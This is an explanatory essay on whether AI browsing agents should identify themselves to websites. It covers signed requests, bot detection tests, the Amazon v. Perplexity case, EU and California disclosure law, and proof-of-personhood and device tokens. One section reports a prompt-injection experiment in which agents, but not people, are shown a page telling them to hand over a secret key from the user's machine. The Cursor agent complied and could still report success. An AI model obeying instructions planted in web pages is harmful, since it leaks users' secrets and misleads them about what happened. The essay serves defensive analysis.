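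Agents that identify themselves can still be blocked. Cloudflare signs the requests of its own Browser Rendering service, which runs browsers for customers, but always gives them a bot score of 1, meaning the traffic is almost certainly automated. A website that blocks all traffic with low scores will block this service unless the owner makes an exception. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's Turnstile stopped ChatGPT Agent, which had identified itself, while OpenClaw passed every defence without signing its requests. In Wang and colleagues' study, Cloudflare fully blocked only one agent, Manus, which also identifies itself.

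These two small studies suggest that in early 2026, an operator that declared its agent couldn't count on better treatment from a website whose owner had never thought about agents. Both studies tested default settings, and a site owner who wanted ChatGPT Agent could have let it in.

A website doesn't need a signature to refuse an agent. If a visitor calls itself Comet, the site can turn it away without checking, because few visitors would falsely claim a name that gets them blocked. The site needs a signature only when the name brings a privilege that an impostor would want. Operators therefore risk having their agents blocked as soon as they declare a name, and benefit only when websites start to verify signatures and reward agents that have them.

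Because signing is voluntary, an operator can also sign only on websites that it expects to allow its agents. The railway might then find that signed agents behave very well and conclude that agents in general do, even though the same operators send unsigned agents to websites that have refused them.

### Pages that only agents see

A website that recognises an agent can block it or, worse, show it a page that no person will see. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) tested this on an internal website at JFrog, a software company. People saw ordinary technical documentation, while agents saw a page asking them to prove their identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The coding agent Cursor complied with each of the three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

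The user is unlikely to notice such an attack. Anyone who opens the page to check it gets the harmless version, and so does a security scanner that the website doesn't classify as an agent. The agent can still complete its original task afterwards and report that all went well.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. It used one site and one coding agent, and Zychlinski doesn't report how many attempts he made. A coding agent also has unusual access to the secrets on its user's machine. An agent that books trains from a cloud browser may have no such key to leak, though it may have a card number. The models date from 2025, and some newer ones resist planted instructions far better.

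Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors, whereas agents using Web Bot Auth sign their requests to identify themselves. Signing helps a malicious site target an agent because it identifies the agent with certainty and names its operator, and an attacker who knows the model can tailor malicious text to its weaknesses. The added risk is probably small for most cloud agents, since their fingerprints already reveal that they are agents. It is larger for an agent in the user's own browser, which a malicious site might otherwise mistake for the user.

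Hiding also protects the user poorly, because it fails whenever the site detects the agent. Zychlinski's other suggestions don't depend on hiding. An agent can treat everything it reads on the web as untrusted, and separate the part that reads pages from the part that makes decisions. Security companies can visit a site under several identities and compare the pages they get, which would also reveal milder abuses, such as a railway quoting declared agents a higher fare.

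### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal dispute about undeclared agents began when Amazon wanted Perplexity's Comet agent to identify itself and Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon told Perplexity that every AI agent in its store must act transparently and that Comet wasn't welcome. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and it alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got round it. Amazon sued in November.

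In its public statement on Comet, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) makes more practical complaints: that Comet doesn't offer to add products to an existing delivery, that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security, and that hiding the agent interferes with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

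Perplexity argues that the agent belongs to the user. In a November 2025 post that Sneos (2025) reproduced, it says an assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" because it visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. It adds that companies have no right to discriminate against users for the AI they have chosen.

Both analogies leave something out. A delivery app deals with the restaurant as a separate business, whereas Comet works inside the customer's account and browser. And being allowed to send an assistant to a shop doesn't give someone the right to conceal that the visitor is an assistant. The two sides disagree about whether shops may refuse declared agents. If shops had to serve them on equal terms, Perplexity would lose little by declaring Comet. But Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the user-agent string Perplexity declined to use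 would have let Amazon identify the agent and block it.

Each company also has a commercial interest in its principle. Amazon demonstrated its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, in April 2025, and Perplexity might become a rival, according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*.

In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a temporary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots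 Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Perplexity then argued that the order would let platforms use criminal law against competing technology that their own users had chosen to install, according to the summary of its brief in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). In *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the digital rights group EFF, Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organisations supported Perplexity and asked the court to reverse the order.

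On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. On these facts, the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool and not a person. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals merely for using such a browser.

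The court found that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken this law by failing to identify its agent. It left open whether agents ought to identify themselves and whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

The ruling protects Perplexity because its agent works through the user's browser, which makes it hardest for a website to recognise. Ropes & Gray warn that a court might decide differently about a system that contacts the website from its own servers, as cloud agents do. Operators of cloud agents can most easily sign their requests, but they therefore have weaker legal protection if a website objects to their visits, which is awkward for anyone who wants agents to declare themselves.

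Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, so the August ruling stands.

Within two weeks, on 21 September, Amazon amended its complaint to rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the August ruling depends on the facts about Comet that were before the court.

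The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the product, and Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. Users who sent Muse to the store got a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions that Amazon's customers had accepted. Amazon recognised Muse even though, by Amazon's account, the agent hadn't declared itself. Staying undeclared therefore doesn't guarantee access to the site of a large company determined to block an agent, though a railway with a smaller security team might not have noticed Muse.

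### What the law requires

In the United States, an agent's duty to identify itself to a website comes mainly from the website's terms. The Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Breaking these terms can be expensive. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles, won its argument under the hacking law but later lost on LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

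Terms of service bind whoever accepted them, usually the customer. The operator decides whether an agent declares itself, but the passenger using it may be the one who breaks the railway's rules. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, which made software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce seats. A railway might similarly be able to sue the maker of a scalping agent without relying on the hacking law.

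Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. If an agent opens a chat with the railway's customer service and a human employee answers, the provider may have to make sure the employee is told. Article 50 does not require disclosure to the server when the same agent requests the timetable.

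California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to encourage a sale or influence a vote by misleading people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of its messages. A bot that poses as a satisfied passenger to sell rail passes could break this law. The law probably doesn't cover an agent that buys one ticket at the listed price, because the agent isn't deceiving anyone about the purchase.

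An agent can therefore make one kind of disclosure without the other. The railway's server can identify the sender from a signature in a request header, but an employee in a chat window never sees it. If the agent instead writes "I am an AI assistant" in the chat, the employee knows, but the server has nothing it can verify. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure of an agent's AI nature, to users or third parties, for 21 of the 30 agents. Companies that sell agent platforms to businesses generally leave disclosure to their customers.

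### Objections to credentials

Critics of signed credentials worry most about who will decide which signatures count. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth without a gatekeeper's approval, but the key is of little use until websites act on it. OpenAI's instructions show how this works for ChatGPT. Vercel admits it because Vercel already has an entry for it, while on other services the site owner may have to find the provider's name for the agent and add a rule. A student who starts signing an agent's requests today would have a valid signature, but these services would not yet have an entry for the agent.

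Cloudflare has an especially strong position. It employs one of the draft's two authors, filters traffic for a large share of the web, and chose the first four agents for its signed category. It also runs a browser service in that category. None of this shows that Cloudflare has favoured anyone, and its own service gets a bot score of 1, the same as any obvious bot. Still, if websites came to expect signatures, an operator that Cloudflare declined to list would have trouble reaching much of the web.

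Signing takes only a few lines of code and a web address. The greater burden for a small operator is asking every such company for recognition, work that large operators can spread over millions of users. Goose's place among the first four shows that free, open-source software can gain recognition too, though Block, the company behind it, is not a small operator.

A website's terms can require agents to identify themselves, as Amazon's already do. This weakens the reply, open to Meunier and Major, that signing is voluntary. Gillmor's price-checking bot would break the rules of any shop with the same requirement, and Rescorla and Barnes's anonymous scheme would help only if shops accepted it as identification.

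Concerns about users' privacy are easier to answer, because a signature needn't identify the user. The draft standard has addressed this since at least October 2025, when *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (Meunier, 2025) included sections headed "No Human Correlation" and "Minimizing Tracking Risks". A passenger who uses a large cloud agent may reveal less to the railway than one who visits its website directly, because the railway sees the operator's browser and IP address instead of the passenger's.

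This protection disappears when only one person uses a key. The people most likely to run their own agent include those who don't trust a large company with their browsing. Under this system, they would be the easiest to track.

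## What can a site do about agents that do not declare themselves?

A valid signature shows which operator sent a request, but a site can learn almost nothing from a missing one, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Suppose a site gets a million visits, 2,000 of them from agents, and 1,900 of those agent visits are signed. The unsigned visits include 998,000 from people and 100 from agents. If the site blocked all unsigned visits, it would turn away every human visitor to stop those 100 agent visits.

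In economic theory, silence becomes suspicious once honest parties can easily prove themselves. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to agents. If agents that work for trustworthy people can prove it, those that offer no proof start to look untrustworthy. This could work on a marketplace where everyone knows which accounts are assistants. On an ordinary website, most visitors who offer no proof are people, so an undeclared agent does not stand out.

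Published proposals offer four ways to deal with undeclared agents. A site can use detection on visitors that do not sign their requests, ask for proof that a person or a genuine device is behind a visit, or apply the same rules to all visitors. Governments and standards bodies can also press the companies that build and run agents to make them traceable.

A concert sale is a harder test of these ideas than a railway booking, because tickets run out in minutes and resell at a profit. Suppose a ticket seller puts 20,000 seats on sale, with a limit of four per customer. One fan sends a cloud assistant that signs its requests. Another fan asks an assistant in their own Chrome browser to buy two tickets, and it doesn't declare itself. A reseller uses 500 undeclared agents, each with its own network address and payment card, to try to buy 2,000 tickets. The seller wants to serve both fans and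 stop the reseller.

### Detection as a backstop

The seller could check signatures first, give signed agents a known route with its own limits, and use fingerprints and traps only on everyone else. The order of the checks matters. Fayolle and colleagues tested two combinations of four defences on 16 agent set-ups, counting different models and modes separately. The combination of free, open-source tools let four through. The combination that relied on Cloudflare's products let ten through and stopped six, including ChatGPT Agent, the only one that signed its requests. A seller that ran those defences before checking signatures could block the fan's signed assistant and admit part of the fleet.

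When some agents identify themselves with signatures, fewer are left to find, but each of the detector's flags is less likely to be correct. If agents make 0.2% of visits and half of them start to sign, agents' share of the unsigned visits falls to about 0.1%. For the railway's hypothetical detector, the share of flags that are correct would fall from about 22% to 12%. The remaining agents are also the hardest to recognise, because they run in users' own browsers or their operators hide them.

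A backstop can wait before deciding whether a visitor is an agent. Cloudflare's Precursor, a 2026 product, watches a visitor's whole session instead of relying on a single check, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. That gives the detector more evidence, but it takes time (about a minute in *FP-Agent*), and on a ticket site the best seats could be gone by then.

Unlike most sites, the ticket seller can wait a day before issuing tickets. In that time it could look for groups of orders that share an unusual browser build or typing rhythm, and cancel them. A fleet of 500 agents produces such groups unless its operator takes care to vary every agent. The fan's browser assistant places a single order and would probably escape notice, but that does the seller no harm, since it wanted to sell that fan two tickets.

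### Proof that a person exists

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues gave the first full account of the idea, though it draws on decades of work on anonymous credentials. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that the applicant is a person and that it hasn't already given them a credential. Part of the check has to rely on something offline, such as an appearance in person or a passport. The design relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 couldn't pass for a person face to face or forge advanced cryptography.

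The credential then stays on the holder's phone. When the holder buys a ticket, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid credential, together with a pseudonym that works only with this seller. The pseudonym is the same on every visit, so the seller can count the holder's tickets and keep out someone it has banned. The holder has a different pseudonym at any other website, and the two sites can't match the pseudonyms even if the issuer helps.

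Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, each giving one credential per person, so that no single issuer controls who can use the web. A buyer could then get around a seller's limit by using several credentials. If the seller accepted five issuers and allowed four tickets per credential, a determined buyer could get 20.

The main weakness is that the credential proves a person enrolled but doesn't establish who is clicking now. A fan can present it and then let the browser assistant carry on. Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to AI systems for money, much as bot operators already pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. They suggest that sites which forbid such handovers look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours, which means these sites would still have to detect agents.

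They reply that a credential still limits scale. To buy 2,000 tickets at four per credential, a reseller would need credentials from 500 people instead of 500 browser profiles. Recruiting those people is slow and risky, though not necessarily expensive. If each person lent a credential for €20, each ticket would cost €5 more, which a reseller making €50 per ticket could easily afford.

The best-known working system is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. By April 2026, it had scanned 18 million people, who had used their credentials 150 million times, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. Those 18 million are roughly one in 450 people worldwide.

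Concert tickets are one of its first uses. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* describes tickets reserved for World ID holders at Ricardo Arjona's November 2025 shows in Guatemala. TheGrio's *As Usher & Chris Brown, and other summer tours kick off* (2026) reports that World introduced Concert Kit in April 2026, which lets an artist set aside part of a show's tickets for verified people.

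World claims that its checks stopped more than 100,000 bot requests at a trial concert while nearly 1,000 verified people got free tickets, according to Gizmodo's *Jared Leto and Sam Altman say they can thwart ticket scalper bots*. This is weak evidence because a request without a World ID may come from a fan who has never used an Orb, and the figure depends on how well World can tell that fan from a bot. A small free concert also gives resellers less reason to recruit people than a stadium tour does.

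People have already sold World IDs. World once estimated "a few hundred instances" among more than 1.7 million sign-ups, and Singapore later investigated seven people suspected of selling accounts, according to The Defiant's *Worldcoin pilots face auth account verification to prevent fraud*. World's estimate would leave out any sales it never discovered. The company began testing a face check in response, which makes a bought ID harder to use because the original holder has to be present. But the fan could still pass the check and then hand over to the assistant.

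World's AgentKit now also lets verified people openly delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then prove that a unique person is behind it (The Defiant, *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*). With such a system, the ticket seller could treat both fans' assistants the same way and apply its limit of four tickets per person, whether a person or an agent buys them. The seller would not learn whether the visitor is human, but it probably never needed to.

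Requiring a credential excludes people who don't have one. Adler and colleagues note that around 850 million people have no official identity document, and a sale open only to World ID holders would shut out most of an artist's fans. Reserving only some of the tickets for credential holders, as Concert Kit does, limits the harm but leaves the rest open to the fleet of agents.

### Proof of a genuine device

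Device tokens, such as the Private Access Tokens Apple introduced in 2022, vouch for a device instead of a person. Apple uses keys and privileged code built into the device to prove what software it is running. Based on that proof, an issuer gives the device a small batch of one-time tokens. The device disguises each token before the issuer signs it and removes the disguise afterwards, so the signature remains valid but the issuer can't recognise the token when it is used at a website. The ticket seller learns only that the request came from an approved device that is still within its limit.

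A token reveals even less than a personhood credential about who is in control. If a fan lets an assistant use the browser on an approved laptop, the laptop is still genuine. hCaptcha argues that attackers know how to automate real phones and that these tokens "do not really address humanity verification at all". hCaptcha sells a competing kind of check, but it is right on this point. The tokens would still hinder the reseller, who might need a few hundred phones to run 500 agents within the limits.

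Mozilla's *PACT* raises a different objection, about who decides which devices count. Google's Web Environment Integrity, a similar plan that the company abandoned in 2023, would have certified the browser as well as the device, so sites could have refused any browser they had not approved. Apple's tokens reveal less, but if websites required them, people would have to buy expensive hardware from a few manufacturers to use the web. Mozilla would be among the losers because it makes the Firefox browser, but that doesn't make the objection wrong, and people with old Linux laptops would lose too.

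### Rules that ignore who is visiting

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says there is no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the fan who would otherwise have booked them. If that is right, the seller can stop trying to tell agents from humans and limit what any visitor can do.

The seller could limit how fast each visitor sends requests, but it needs a way to tell visitors apart. Network addresses work badly for this, because many people can share one. Cloudflare gives the example of a site that allows ten requests a second from an ordinary address and 100 from a shared one. The reseller's 500 agents, each on its own address, would stay under either limit. Mozilla concludes that a rate limit works only when it depends on something scarce that an attacker can't easily copy.

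Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, would let many things serve as that scarce resource. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reported in June 2026 that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify are developing the protocol together. A company that already has a relationship with the user, such as a paid subscription or an account in good standing, acts as an anchor, the same role as in Rescorla and Barnes' scheme for bots. The anchor gives the user's browser an endorsement. When the user reaches the ticket seller, the browser exchanges the endorsement for a credential that contains a hidden counter.

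The seller can raise the counter after good behaviour and lower it after bad, but learns only whether the counter is above a threshold. This improves on Privacy Pass, the protocol that Apple's tokens use, where a visitor who receives 100 tokens and misbehaves after the first few can still spend the rest. PACT could also accommodate agents. The browser assistant could carry its fan's credential, making the fan accountable for what the assistant did, and the operator of the signed assistant could act as an anchor for its own agents.

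To protect privacy, PACT hides from the seller which anchor vouched for a visitor. So the seller has to give every new credential the same starting allowance, which Mozilla says must suit the weakest anchor the seller accepts. If one anchor asks only for a phone number, the reseller can buy 500 numbers. Honest visitors could earn a larger allowance over time, but many fans visit a ticket site only once or twice a year. Several sites could share one set of counters, though Mozilla admits that this risks concentrating power in a few companies. PACT is also still a sketch and hasn't had the full security analysis it needs.

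Cloudflare says a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. Most of the web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return with a new account. Logging in through a large company makes visitors accountable but reveals who they are. Personhood credentials and PACT try to combine anonymity with accountability, which probably requires someone to decide which issuers to trust. According to Cloudflare, no widely deployed system yet gives the same party both anonymity and accountability.

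Proof of work requires visitors to spend computing time on a calculation. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, every agent passed the one set by Anubis. Anubis stopped three simple download programs, but mainly because they couldn't run the page's script, so the result is weak evidence about whether the required computing time would deter anyone.

By a rough estimate, proof of work probably wouldn't deter the reseller. If the calculation took two seconds, 500 agents would need less than 17 minutes of computing in total, while a crawler that had to repeat it for each of ten million pages would need about 230 days. Proof of work is therefore a reasonable defence against bulk copying but a poor one for valuable purchases, and it delays people with old phones the most. Agents cost more to run than simple scrapers because each needs a language model and a full browser. Fayolle and colleagues think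 this currently limits large fleets to well-funded operators, but they expect the cost gap to narrow.

A deposit has much the same flaw, though it looks tougher. Suppose everyone who joins the queue pays €50 and gets it back a week later. The reseller ties up €25,000 for 500 agents and, at 5% annual interest, loses about €24. A fan who can't spare €50 can't join the queue. The deposit would hurt the reseller only if the seller could detect breaches of the rules and kept the money when it found one. Adler and colleagues similarly argue that charging for access weighs most on people with low incomes and does too little against the most profitable abuse.

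The seller could also ask the cardholder to confirm each purchase on a separate device. Okta, a login company, and Vercel are working with World on tools to check that a real person approved an AI system's action, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). A confirmation step would protect both fans if an assistant picked the wrong date or a malicious page hijacked it, and it would work whether a person or an assistant had done the earlier clicking. It would take every buyer a few seconds and exclude anyone without a second device. The reseller would still confirm all 500 orders, though doing so within minutes might require some staff.

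Some ticket sellers restrict entry before the sale begins. Queue-it, which sells online waiting rooms, describes one such concert sale in *Behind-the-scenes of an onsale*. About 100,000 invited and verified visitors were waiting when the sale opened, another 38,000 joined over the next three hours, and the company says it blocked more than three million bots. Requiring an invitation evidently kept out many requests that lacked one, but the figures don't show how many of the 138,000 places went to resellers who had obtained invitations.

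The seller could also draw lots among everyone who arrives before noon. This would remove the fleet's speed advantage without delaying or testing anyone. But extra entries would then be worth more, so the draw would need a reliable limit of one entry per person.

### Making agents traceable at the source

Some researchers would place duties on the companies that develop and run agents, rather than leave the seller to deal with each agent as it arrives. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that could link an action to a particular agent and to its user, developer and operator. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each running instance, such as a single chat session. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large impact, such as in financial transactions.

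Like a hashed user ID, this would let the ticket seller block one misbehaving agent without blocking the operator's other users. The identifier would have to work outside the operator's own systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* therefore distinguishes local identifiers, which are unique within one domain, from global ones, which others can use across the internet and the operator can match to a local one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could connect several sub-agents to the agent that created them, so splitting an order among them wouldn't hide its origin.

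The same paper concedes that identifiers leave the same gap as signatures. A business that deals only with agents could demand an identifier from every visitor, but this would be harder for one that also serves people. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to single out particular agents and their users. Users would also lose their anonymity unless the operator kept the link between each identifier and its user private.

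A legal duty to declare agents could work even where a website can't enforce it. The company behind the fan's browser assistant has a public product and a known address, so a regulator could fine it for leaving out the identifier. Such a duty might turn most undeclared assistants into declared ones, which fingerprinting can't do.

A traceability law would do much less about the reseller's fleet. The reseller can run a freely downloadable model with open-source software and delete the part that adds the identifier. Adler and colleagues point out that people can already remove the watermarking function from some open-source AI models this way. The law would give prosecutors another charge once they had caught the reseller, but it wouldn't help the seller recognise the fleet at noon.

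NIST, the American standards agency, is working on a narrower problem. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how to identify agents and control what they may do. The project would come from a NIST centre that produces practical designs for businesses. The paper covers agents that can access enterprise systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. A bank could use the project's results to find out which of its own agents opened a customer's file.

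The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Ticket sellers would benefit if companies later attached the same identifiers to agents that visit other people's websites. Makers of commercial assistants might well do that, but a reseller with a hidden fleet of agents has no reason to.
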